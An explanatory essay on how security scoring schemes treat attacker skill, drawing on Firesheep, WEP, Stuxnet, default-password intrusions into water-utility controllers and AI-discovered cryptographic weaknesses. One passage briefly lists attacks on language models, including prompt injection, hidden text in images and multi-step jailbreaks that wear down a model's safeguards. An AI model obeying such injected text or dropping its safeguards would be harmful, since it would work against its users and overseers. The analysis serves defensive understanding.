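# How threat models change when the attacker needs no skill

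## How security estimates take account of attacker skill

Security engineering is the work of protecting systems from people who would misuse them, and most estimates of danger in the field depend partly on what those people know how to do. Engineers have usually worried less about a flaw that only a few specialists could use than about one that anyone could. They judge attackers' skill as part of a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they can do, what they want and what must be protected. For the front door of a block of flats, the attacker might be a thief who has ten minutes and a few hand tools and wants the bicycles in the hallway. The attack surface is every point where an outsider can give a system input or otherwise act on it. Here it includes the lock, the entry keypad, the ground-floor windows and the residents, who may hold the door for a stranger. An exploit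 is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to attack a system, such as a way of working a strip of plastic past a badly fitted latch.

Skill matters at several points in this example. Somebody had to notice that the latch gives way, and somebody has to work the plastic, which may take practice. If a shop starts selling a ready-cut strip with a diagram on the packet, the buyer can skip the noticing and most of the practice. The skill to find an attack, the skill to use an attack that somebody else found, and the skill that a tool supplies are different quantities and can change at different times. The standard scoring schemes treat them quite differently.

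### Scoring the effort of an attack

The Common Criteria are an international standard under which laboratories test security products and national bodies certify them. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) contains a points table for attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs. Evaluators add up points for five factors:

- elapsed time, from 0 for a day or less to 19 for more than six months;
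- expertise, with 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert and 8 for experts in several fields;
- knowledge of the target, from 0 for public information to 11 for secrets that a few individuals hold;
- window of opportunity, from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access;
- equipment, from 0 for standard items to 9 for several kinds of custom-built apparatus.

A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient person is familiar with how that type of product behaves, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks.

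In an invented example, an expert spends eleven weeks working out how to break an electronic hotel lock, using equipment that measures the chip's power consumption and documents that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement. The expert then needs a few minutes at a guest's door. Later the expert publishes a program online that does the same job from an ordinary laptop, and a layman downloads it.

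| Factor | Expert working from scratch | Layman with the finished tool |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under three months: 10 | Under a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 24 | 1 |

A total of 20 to 24 counts as "High" attack potential, and 0 to 9 counts as "Basic". The Common Criteria have five levels of vulnerability testing. The same lock with the same flaw meets the lower four levels and fails the most demanding one if only the 24-point attack can open it, but fails all five if the 1-point attack can.

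The methodology allows for this. Evaluators count simple attack scripts and internet downloads as standard equipment, worth no points, and according to its text on expertise, the usual link between expertise and equipment breaks down once other people create easy tools and distribute them freely. It also describes the point values as not mathematically proven. An evaluator who rated the hotel lock after the program came out would therefore reach the low score, but the 24 points given a month earlier, though correct at the time, depended on nobody publishing such a program.

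Some attacks need no expert at any stage. The methodology's worked example is a terminal that asks for a code of four to six digits, with no digit repeated and no runs such as 3456. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible codes, or 5,026 after removing the 14 rising or falling runs. The terminal locks for an hour at the sixth wrong entry, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can try five codes every five minutes without locking it. Finding the right code takes 2,513 tries on average, or about 42 hours. The attack scores 1, and the methodology notes that a layman could do it.

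European smartcard evaluators separate finding an attack from using it. In *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, "identification" covers creating the attack and showing that it succeeds, and "exploitation" covers repeating it on another device, for instance "once a script is published on the Internet". ENISA tells evaluators to assume that a different attacker repeats the attack using the first attacker's instructions. It calls this a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share what they find.

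Evaluators score each phase separately. On these tables the hotel-lock attack earns 15 points for identification (5 for time, 5 for expertise, 2 for restricted knowledge, 3 for equipment) and 5 for exploitation, if the layman needs an afternoon and a laptop. Evaluators then report the sum, 20, because both phases together make up the complete attack. That total describes the difficulty of the first attack. Everyone after the expert faces a 5-point attack, so a hotel manager who relies on the 20 overestimates the difficulty of later attacks by 15 points. ENISA corrects for this in one situation, when a new attack method applies to many products. The certification body then sets a date after which evaluators stop awarding points for having developed the method.

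Neither table accounts for how many people might attempt an attack. Attack potential measures the effort behind one attack. The Common Criteria methodology also discusses motivation, but states that it is hard to convert into a probability of attack except at the extremes. The omission matters more for networked devices than for a card that a thief must physically hold. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, show the general and smartcard points side by side. They also describe the scaling of attacks as "catastrophic" and rate remote attacks as of much greater interest than physical ones.

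### Two questions about skill

The Risk Rating Methodology from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, multiplies likelihood by impact. Likelihood is the average of eight scores between 0 and 9. Four scores describe the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and number. The other four describe how easy the flaw is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how well known it is, and how likely the victim is to notice an attack. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or above is high. Skill affects two of the scores. Attackers with no technical skills score 1 and those with penetration-testing skills score 9, while a flaw scores 1 for ease of exploitation if the attack is only theoretical and 9 if automated tools are available.

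Contributors to OWASP's old wiki argued at length over whether the first of those scales should give an unskilled attacker a 1 or a 9. In August 2018, under the talk page heading "Stop Edit War", a contributor called Jameswartell complained that the last five edits had consisted of people reversing one another. Another contributor, kxp43, argued for 9 using the example of a one-click exploit that reveals every valid credit card number. Even a baby could run it, so the likelihood could hardly be higher, yet scoring the unskilled attacker 1 would lower the estimate. Jameswartell replied that this confused the attackers with the flaw, because the exploit would already score 9 for ease of exploitation. The disputed score was meant to reflect the skill of the likely attackers, since one company's systems attract foreign intelligence services while its entertainment software does not, even if both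 contain the same bug.

Jameswartell had the better reading of the method, and OWASP has kept the scale that way round, with a notice that it will accept no more edits on the subject. But kxp43 had noticed a real problem. Risk rises with the skill of the attackers and falls with the skill the attack needs. When a tool comes out, the attack needs less skill, and the typical attacker becomes less skilled too, because newcomers arrive. A rater who records the drop in attackers' skill lowers the risk estimate just when the risk has risen.

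An example using OWASP's scales shows how large the effect is. Suppose only a small group of experts can exploit a flaw, and with difficulty. Skill scores 9, number of attackers 2 and ease of exploitation 3. With the other five factors held at 5, the average is 4.9. If an automated tool then lets unskilled members of the public exploit the flaw, skill scores 1, number 9 and ease 9. The average rises only to 5.5, because the lower skill score cancels more than half of the increase from the other two. OWASP tells raters to use the worst-case group of attackers, so a careful rater would also score the experts with the tool, which gives 5.6. The method therefore rates a small group of experts as a slightly greater threat than the unskilled public. If the tool's release also makes the flaw public knowledge, both averages rise to about 6, with the experts still slightly higher. Users of the method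 can change the weights, and probably should for flaws with a public tool.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, leaves out the attacker's skill. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, tells analysts to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the flaw, and they need not consider how anyone found it. FIRST had already added guidance to version 3.1 to assume an attacker with advanced knowledge of the target's weaknesses. The metric closest to skill in name, attack complexity, is rated low or high depending on the target's defences. It is low if the exploit works every time, even if inventing it took great skill, and high if the attacker must get round a protection such as a randomised memory layout or obtain a secret particular to that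 target.

CERT/CC, a centre in the United States that coordinates the handling of software flaws, records on its *Attack Complexity* page how the definition of that term has changed. The definitions first referred to "specialized access conditions", such as a brief window of time or a victim who opens an email, and later to conditions beyond the attacker's control. None of them concerns the attacker's training.

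A CVSS base score thus assumes, roughly as ENISA's exploitation phase does, that the flaw has already been found. Publishing an attack therefore affects it less than the Common Criteria total, which includes the effort of discovery. The number of possible attackers does affect CVSS scoring indirectly. FIRST rates attacks over a network as more severe partly on the assumption that more people can mount them, and an analyst may lower the score while no exploit code is public and no attack has occurred. But the base score cannot distinguish a flaw that three people could exploit this year from one that anybody could.

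### Ability without skill

Bruce Schneier, an American writer on security, named this difference in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, an essay of July 2026. He argues that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, and that computers have separated them. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could bring the internet down in half an hour. Schneier attributes some of this claim to bravado, but whatever ability they had came from understanding the systems. The "script kiddies" of the same era, who ran tools written by others without understanding them, had some of their ability with almost none of their skill. The number of possible attackers grew as the tools spread, and Schneier expects AI to increase it much faster.

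Schneier also argues that training discourages misuse. Any doctor could poison someone and any bridge engineer could bring down a bridge, but murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long process of acquiring such skills "also instills a moral and ethical code". People who get the ability without the training, he says, tend to be outsiders who aren't bound by a profession's rules.

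Two readers offered a rival explanation in the comments under Schneier's essay. One, Winter, pointed out that it takes five years or more to become an engineer and over ten to become a physician, and that dangerous students must hide their intentions the whole time because teachers tend to fail students they think are dangerous. Most people bent on harm would look for something easier. The other, Clive Robinson, added that such people generally want quick access to the means of harm and lack the outlook needed to finish a professional education. On this account, training deters impatient people and screens out some of the others, even if it doesn't make anyone a better person.

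Neither side has much evidence except that few doctors commit murder, which both explanations predict. The explanations differ on what happens once training is no longer needed. If training instils norms, the newcomers are ordinary people without a professional code, and most of them won't want to attack anything. If training deters and screens, the requirement kept out people who wanted to do harm quickly, and they will be over-represented among those who take up the new ability. The screening explanation is more worrying for a threat model and seems at least as plausible. Both give reason not to assume that new attackers will be as restrained as the old experts.

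Another commenter argued that the number of attackers doesn't matter, because defences that stop one script kiddie will stop them all. This is true if they all run the same program against a system that blocks it, but not if they vary what they do, or if success depends partly on chance, so that repeated attempts raise the odds.

### How the need for skill disappears

An attack can stop requiring skill because someone packages it as a tool, because the target accepts plain language, or because an AI does the work.

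Packaging is the oldest route and the one that the scoring schemes handle best. One person does the expert work and everybody else uses the result. Robinson argued that educated people who turn to harm often prefer to build devices for others to use, as the author of a script does for script kiddies. The users can do real damage. In *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, published in Communications of the ACM, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig describes the crime groups Lapsus$ and Killnet as successful script kiddies, who relied on deceiving people and flooding websites with traffic. Practical attacks on cryptography have also spread through packaging. It matters in industrial plants too, where the IEC 62443 standards grade security levels partly by the attacker's skill. Packaging requires an expert who decides to share, and defenders can watch for the release and respond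 to it.

An attack on a target that accepts plain language may not need to be packaged into a tool before an unskilled person can use it. People on the telephone have always been such targets, and so are language models, the AI systems that read and write text. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) sorted fifty attacks on language models and their infrastructure by the sophistication they demand. It rates an attack "low" if it takes a single step, such as a simple malicious prompt, or needs little expertise, or needs no inside knowledge of the model. Ratings vary even within one kind of attack. Hiding hostile text in an image rates low, because basic prompt-writing and trial and error are enough, while altering individual pixels to mislead the model rates high. When the paper scored the risks for schools and universities, all four attacks it singled out as critical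 worked through what someone writes to the model. They included direct injection, which adds the attacker's own instructions, and the multi-step jailbreak, which persuades a model to drop its safeguards over several turns. The simplest of these would score close to zero on the Common Criteria table from the first day, both for the person who finds the attack and for anyone who copies it.

When an AI does the work, an attack may be as complex as ever even though the person behind it contributes little more than the intention. Estimates of how much AI can do for unskilled attackers have changed quickly. In 2025, experts interviewed by Communications of the ACM thought novices would benefit mostly from ready-made tools aimed at known flaws, and would lack the computing power for the stronger models. One of them, Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology, said that attacks on industrial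 control systems require deep knowledge of the particular site, which AI tools alone may not provide. By July 2026, Schneier was writing that most current AI systems, not only the leading ones, can carry out cyberattacks automatically, and that they still work better for skilled users but need less and less prompting. Uzun's point about site knowledge may hold up longer than the one about computing power, because even a very capable AI can't work out from general knowledge which valve a given controller opens.

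An AI can supply the skill to find an attack, whereas packaging supplies only the skill to use one, and this is the important difference for risk estimates. In the hotel-lock example, no expert would have to spend eleven weeks on the attack and then choose to publish it, so the manufacturer would have no release to react to. The 24 points could disappear while the evaluator's report still looked correct. In their joint statement on AI and hacking, which prompted Schneier's essay, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years".

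## Cryptography: expert discoveries and tools anyone can run

Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers will be well informed. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher must stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He reasoned that an army's cipher passes through many hands, so the enemy will eventually capture a manual or bribe a clerk. If the cipher's safety depends only on the key, a short secret such as a word or a number, the army can then quickly change the key instead of inventing a new method and retraining everybody.

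Modern ciphers that meet this standard rely on the amount of computation needed to break them. The design of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, is entirely public. Its shortest keys have 128 bits, which allows 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, different keys. A billion machines each testing a trillion keys a second would need more than five billion years, on average, to find the right one. Expertise doesn't help an attacker who can only try keys, so the points for expertise in an attack potential score hardly matter for this kind of attack.

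Good cryptography stays secure when attackers know its design, but all this assumes that nobody knows a much faster method than trying keys. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) gives the standard example from another branch of cryptography. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy and recovering them from the product seems to be hard, but mathematicians have basically never proved that any problem of this type is hard in the way cryptography needs. Cryptographers trust that these problems are hard because many able people have looked for a shortcut in public and failed.

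### Finding the mistakes

Experts rarely find shortcuts in a cipher's mathematics. More often they find mistakes in how people design a system around the cipher, write the software or use it. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a free operating system, made a small change that left the system's key-making software with only about 32,000 possible results for each common type of key, few enough for a computer to try in hours. Anybody could read the code, but about twenty months passed before Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, noticed the problem in May 2008. Other people soon published complete lists of the weak keys, so attackers no longer had to understand what had gone wrong.

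The original encryption for Wi-Fi, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), had a faulty design. In the summer of 2001, the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published a paper showing that an eavesdropper could work out a network's key by listening to enough of its traffic. Within weeks, programmers released AirSnort, a free program that captured the traffic and calculated the key. Its users needed a suitable wireless card, some familiarity with Linux and patience, but no knowledge of cryptography. The industry released a replacement for WEP in 2003, but many owners kept using their old equipment for years.

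### Firesheep

In October 2010, Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser, removed most of the skill that another attack still required. The cryptography was sound, but websites stopped using it after login.

When somebody logs in to a website, the server checks the password and sends back a session cookie, a short piece of text that the browser attaches to every later request so that the site knows who is asking. Anyone who copies the cookie can act as that user without learning the password. In 2010 most big sites, including Facebook and Twitter, used HTTPS to encrypt everything between the browser and the website during login, but left the rest of the visit, including the cookie, unencrypted.

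Wi-Fi made the cookies easy to collect because it is radio. Every laptop in a café can receive what the others send and, if the network is unencrypted, read it, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2010) explained to the public. Users had few ways to protect themselves. Many sites' logout buttons deleted the cookie from the user's browser but left stolen copies working. Users who avoided Facebook's site could still expose their Facebook cookie, because the browser also sent it when they loaded another site's page with a "Like" button.

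Specialists knew all this before Eric Butler, a Seattle developer, wrote Firesheep. In *Firesheep, a day later*, he and the security consultant Ian Gallagher listed its predecessors, which included papers and tools dating back to at least 2004. A pair of programs called Ferret and Hamster came out in 2007, Cookie Monster in 2008 and FBController, aimed at Facebook, in 2009. Each got some press, but mostly technical people used them, and very little changed. According to *Inside the Firesheep code* (2010), a programmer's examination of the add-on, moderately knowledgeable people could already do the same with general tools for inspecting network traffic.

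Butler announced Firesheep at the ToorCon security conference in San Diego on 24 October. According to his release post, *Firesheep* (2010), the user joined a busy open network and clicked a button. When anyone nearby visited a site on the add-on's list, that person's name and photograph appeared in a sidebar, and a double click logged the user in to the account. Network Computing's *Releasing Firesheep* reports that its reviewer spent three minutes downloading and installing the add-on before taking over his wife's Facebook session.

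The standard scoring schemes would barely reflect the difference. On the Common Criteria table, the attacker's expertise falls from "proficient" to "layman", a change of three points, and the attack is rated "Basic" both before and after. But the group able to carry it out had grown from people who could read network traffic to anyone who could install a browser add-on.

Butler counted more than 129,000 downloads in just over a day. The total had reached nearly 550,000 a little over a week after the release, according to IT World Canada's *Firesheep not evil, says snooping tool's maker*. In *Firesheep makes it easy for hackers* (2010), the student newspaper The Interrobang put it at a million about two months after the launch. Downloads are a poor measure of how many accounts people broke into, because some users wanted to test their own security and some copies didn't work. A self-described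 novice at the Daily Bruin (2010), UCLA's student paper, tried Firesheep on two campus networks and captured only one login, the reporter's own.

Butler released Firesheep because he believed websites had a duty to protect their users and had ignored it for too long. *Firesheep* (Butler and Gallagher, 2010), a talk that December, pointed out that SSL, the encryption behind HTTPS, had existed since 1994 for this purpose. Butler wanted people to judge the tool by how many sites adopted proper security, and wrote that true success would come "when Firesheep no longer works at all". Critics accepted the aim but objected to the method. Network Computing's reviewer called the release the wrong action, and *A Woolly Decision* (2010), a student editorial in The Harvard Crimson, called it ill-conceived. Microsoft set its antivirus software to detect the add-on, which Butler called censorship.

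### How much Firesheep did for HTTPS

Large sites usually offered full HTTPS as a setting first and made it the default later.

| Site | Optional for the whole visit | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | July 2008 | January 2010 |
| Facebook | January 2011 | July 2013 (from November 2012 in North America) |
| Twitter | March 2011 | February 2012 |
| Yahoo Mail | January 2013 | January 2014 |

Tools that exploited the same weakness had existed for years before Firesheep, but they had persuaded almost nobody to act. Facebook offered full HTTPS three months after Firesheep's release, and Twitter did so after five. This contrast is the best evidence that Firesheep mattered. The add-on differed from the earlier tools mainly in being easy to use, which brought it publicity because journalists and executives could watch it work on their own accounts.

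But other events also pushed sites toward HTTPS. Gmail had made the change nine months before Firesheep, just after Google disclosed that hackers in China had broken into its systems. Facebook introduced its setting shortly after somebody used Tunisian internet providers to steal Facebook passwords on a large scale during the uprising there. The company had countered that attack partly by moving Tunisian users to HTTPS. Yahoo changed its default months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. Concern that encrypting every page would slow sites down also held them back. Butler and Gallagher thought this concern was exaggerated and cited Gmail as proof that a huge service could do it.

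Firesheep probably led Facebook and Twitter to introduce their optional settings earlier, perhaps by a year or more. The case that it led to the defaults is much weaker, particularly for Facebook, which took 33 months to finish. The defaults mattered more because an optional setting protects only people who know about the problem and look for the setting. People who never changed their settings waited between one and three years for protection from an attack that Firesheep had put within anyone's reach in a day.

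### Whether finding a break still takes an expert

Trained people found the flaws in WEP and cookie handling, but AI systems have begun to find flaws in cryptography too. In July 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find two new attacks, described in the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on earlier attacks against a deliberately shortened version of AES. Neither affects any system in use. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

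Experts still had to check some of the work. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, compared the two results in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anybody can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check, because a computer can verify a formal proof, but often only a human expert can tell whether it proves the right statement. The breaks that are easiest to check are therefore also the easiest to pass on to a layman, since a working program is enough for both.

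By October, Green was predicting that AI would far outperform people at breaking ciphers. Schneier was more optimistic in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026), because cryptographers tend to build in large safety margins. These margins help when an attack gets somewhat faster, as with AES, but they may not help when somebody finds a quick solution to the underlying problem.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have since announced, in a joint statement on 5 December, that while testing unreleased models their researchers separately found that some cryptographic methods in use on the internet are weaker than people had thought. The flaws are mathematical and as old as the methods themselves. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency NIST chose to resist quantum computers. Both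 companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. They named no affected algorithm, are withholding their methods, and are adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The US government had issued its own warning three days earlier. ONCD, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, three federal bodies responsible for digital security, also said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reported that the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. Both descriptions could be accurate if the danger is serious but some way off, though neither the agencies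 nor the companies have published enough for outsiders to judge.

The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, attributed this to a New York Times story based on unnamed sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirmed that the administration had requested a pause but couldn't establish whether all the companies had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. The companies' joint statement didn't mention a pause, and on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

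Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing down discovery. Her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), did support careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond. But people trust cryptography because it has survived decades of open attack, she wrote, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her in their statement, have a more direct interest in not slowing down.

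Her argument about trust applies only partly here, since outside cryptographers can't scrutinise findings that the companies keep secret. Her argument about containment is stronger, but how strong depends on how few people can now find such breaks. The general public still mostly can't. The discoveries came from researchers with unreleased models, and VandeHei reports that the companies think they could plausibly break encryption only with enough computing power. But a rival might steal a model or a file of results, which isn't possible with a cryptographer's years of training. If other countries' laboratories are years behind, a pause would give defenders time to replace vulnerable systems and leave less for a spy to take. If they are only months behind, a pause would mostly deprive defenders of warning. Two companies found these breaks separately, within months, which suggests that a third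 could too, although both are leading American laboratories and their success is weaker evidence about anyone else.

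## Industrial control systems: Stuxnet and the default password

A working program for breaking a cipher is usually all an attacker needs, but someone who breaks into a waterworks still has to work out what the machinery does. For a long time, the engineers who built such plants relied on outsiders being unable to break in or understand the machinery.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that runs a piece of machinery. A PLC at a water tank might start a pump when a sensor shows that the water has fallen below three metres and stop it at five, checking the level many times a second. Engineers often program PLCs in "ladder logic", a diagram that resembles the electrical relay circuits PLCs replaced. A utility may have dozens of controllers spread over a district. Its supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects their readings in one place and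 lets operators change settings remotely through a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI).

The designers of older systems gave little thought to hostile outsiders, because few could get near the equipment. Controllers sat inside a fence on their own wiring, with no link to other networks. Manufacturers used their own equipment and protocols, the formats in which devices exchange commands, and hardly anyone outside the industry had a reason to learn them. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many plants still use, has no passwords in its basic form, so a controller carries out any properly formatted command that reaches it. Much of the protection came from attackers' ignorance of the system, which is close to the opposite of Kerckhoffs's principle.

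That protection has weakened. ISASecure, a certification programme for industrial products, describes how manufacturers moved over two decades from proprietary technology to ordinary products such as Windows and internet networking, while owners linked their control systems to other networks to access the data. Utilities also fitted cellular modems to remote equipment so that staff and contractors could connect to it without visiting the site. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, warned that contractors may have installed modems that nobody documented, so even well-run utilities can miss them. Attackers can find exposed controllers through commercial services that scan the whole internet.

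### Four levels of attacker

IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control, defines its four security levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. This summary is based on the wording in *Security Lifecycles*, a paper from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standards.

| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
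| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

An owner sets a target security level for an installation and compares it with the level the products can support and the level the finished installation achieves. Level 1 covers accidents and casual meddling. *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024), by ISCI, the body that created ISASecure, recommends level 2 as the minimum because level 1 doesn't address intentional attacks.

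The levels are based on the assumption that skill, money and determination rise together. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* assigns criminals and lone hackers to level 2, terrorists and "hacktivists" (people who hack for a political cause) to level 3, and nation states to level 4. Attackers below level 3 are assumed to know nothing about control systems. An owner who expects nobody worse than a lone hacker can therefore choose level 2 and assume that the intruder won't understand the plant.

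### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in June 2010, fits level 4 exactly. It targeted the plant at Natanz where Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall rotors that spin very fast. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged responsibility.

The controllers at Natanz had no internet connection, so Stuxnet spread through USB sticks and local networks. It used four previously unknown flaws in Windows, and its developers signed parts of it with stolen digital certificates to make them look legitimate. A good team of ordinary hackers could have done this much, but the rest required people who knew the plant. Researchers at the security company Symantec found that one part of the code activated only on a particular Siemens controller model running motor drives from two particular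 manufacturers at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then monitored the drives for a couple of weeks or more, raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and returned it to normal. About four weeks later it cut the frequency to 2 hertz for 50 minutes.

Ralph Langner, a German control-systems consultant, analysed another part of Stuxnet, which closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them in a loop during the attack so that neither the operators nor the plant's monitoring systems would notice. The attackers seem to have wanted to wear the centrifuges out over months while Iranian engineers blamed their own equipment. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months to build, with help from other specialists. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the beginning of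 2010, but nobody outside Iran knows how many of them Stuxnet had broken.

Stuxnet also infected some 100,000 computers elsewhere, but it damaged no other plant that researchers know of, because no other plant matched the configuration its code checked for. Anybody could obtain a copy of Stuxnet and reuse its methods of getting into Windows, but the part that attacked the machinery was useless against a different target, which made Stuxnet very different from Firesheep.

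### The default password

According to MeriTalk, the municipal water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, reported on 25 November 2023 that somebody had compromised one of its systems. The device was a controller made by the Israeli company Unitronics, at a station that regulated water pressure for two nearby townships. Its screen displayed an anti-Israel message. Staff switched to manual operation, and nobody lost water.

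The attackers called themselves CyberAv3ngers, and US agencies link them to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They had searched the internet for Unitronics controllers and logged in with the manufacturer's default password, or with no password where the owner had set none. Investigators found similar break-ins across several states, according to WaterISAC (2023), which shares threat information within the water industry. The FBI, CISA and NSA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports a total of at least 75 devices.

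*IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a joint advisory that the FBI, CISA and NSA published on 1 December, described mainly defaced screens. The agencies warned that the attack might put a controller out of action and that the same access could allow worse, but they did not know whether the group had tried anything worse. They later established that it had replaced the controllers' ladder logic with its own, so the group had some skill, although it needed none to get in. The physical effects depended on the site. Soon after the Aliquippa break-in, an attack on a controller of the same make left about 180 households in the west of Ireland without water for two days.

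In January 2024, a water tank in the small town of Muleshoe, Texas, overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes after someone got into the software staff used to operate it remotely. The town took the system offline and ran the equipment by hand. A group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of the controls being manipulated.

On 9 December 2025, NSA (2025), together with the FBI, CISA and more than 20 other bodies, announced an advisory on that group and three related ones. *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* describes a simple method. The hacktivists scan the internet for HMIs that owners have left open to remote-desktop software, and use a program to try default or common passwords. They then change settings on the screen, silence alarms or lock the operators out, and record it all for social media. The groups also pass the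 method on. Sector16, which the agencies call a novice group, formed in January 2025 through collaboration with one of the others and soon claimed intrusions of its own.

This works because an HMI is designed to hide technical details from its users. An operator can raise a tank's maximum level without knowing the controller's protocol or its ladder logic, and so can an intruder using the same labelled buttons. Stuxnet's developers had to write code to command motor drives, but the hacktivists can send commands through the plant's own software, much as Firesheep's users could open other people's sessions from a sidebar.

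The agencies' findings don't match Schneider Electric's table, which lists hacktivists as having skills specific to control systems. The agencies found them "frequently misunderstanding the processes they aim to disrupt". Some didn't know whose system they were in and tried to identify the company afterwards, often incorrectly. They belong in level 2 by skill and method, though many are more determined than the attackers level 2 describes, and some have had help from the Russian state.

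### Damage without understanding

Breaking in through a default password may take no skill, but causing a chosen physical effect and hiding it from the operators until it is done, as Stuxnet did, still takes knowledge of the process. The hacktivists' results mostly support this. Their victims most often reported a temporary loss of view, meaning operators couldn't see the plant on their screens and had to work by hand. The attacks had caused no injuries by the time of the advisory.

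But they had caused some physical damage, and the agencies thought worse could follow because the attackers couldn't predict what their changes would do. Attackers who don't understand an industrial process find it hard to cause a particular kind of harm but much easier to cause some kind of harm, as American water utilities found in the summer of 2026.

Starting on 27 July, attackers targeted internet-connected controllers made by Rockwell Automation. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), they mainly changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords, which cut the operators off. An attacker could do this without knowing whether a controller ran a pump or only reported a water level. Within three days, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. *U.S. investigating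 whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (CBS News, 2026) reported more than 30 affected systems in Minnesota alone. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reported that CISA later counted over 100 attacked systems nationwide for the month, many of which had no firewall between the controller and the internet.

Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. A loss of pressure is dangerous because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, and several communities received boil-water notices. The FBI and EPA found that the severity at each site depended on what the controller did, which model it was and whether staff could take over by hand. Much of the outcome was thus outside the attackers' control. Contractors had set up several of the victims' networks in similar ways, so an attacker who got into one could use the same method on the next.

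Damage like that in the July attacks requires little knowledge, but the attackers may not have been novices. Investigators suspected Iran, whose hackers have studied American control systems for years, and at least one utility found that controller programs had been altered at several sites, which takes more skill than changing a password. For a threat model, the method matters more than the culprit's identity, because a much less capable group could copy most of it. An owner who considers only planned disasters will underestimate the risk from intruders who cause damage without a plan.

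### Knowledge of the plant

More sophisticated attackers can learn about a plant after breaking in. In a separate campaign that US agencies traced back to at least March 2026, an Iranian-affiliated group used the manufacturers' engineering software to connect to exposed controllers and copy their programs. It then changed the programs and loaded them back. At one site, the FBI, CISA and NSA found that the altered program still ran the machinery but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. Other changes disabled shutdowns and alarms or falsified the operators' displays.

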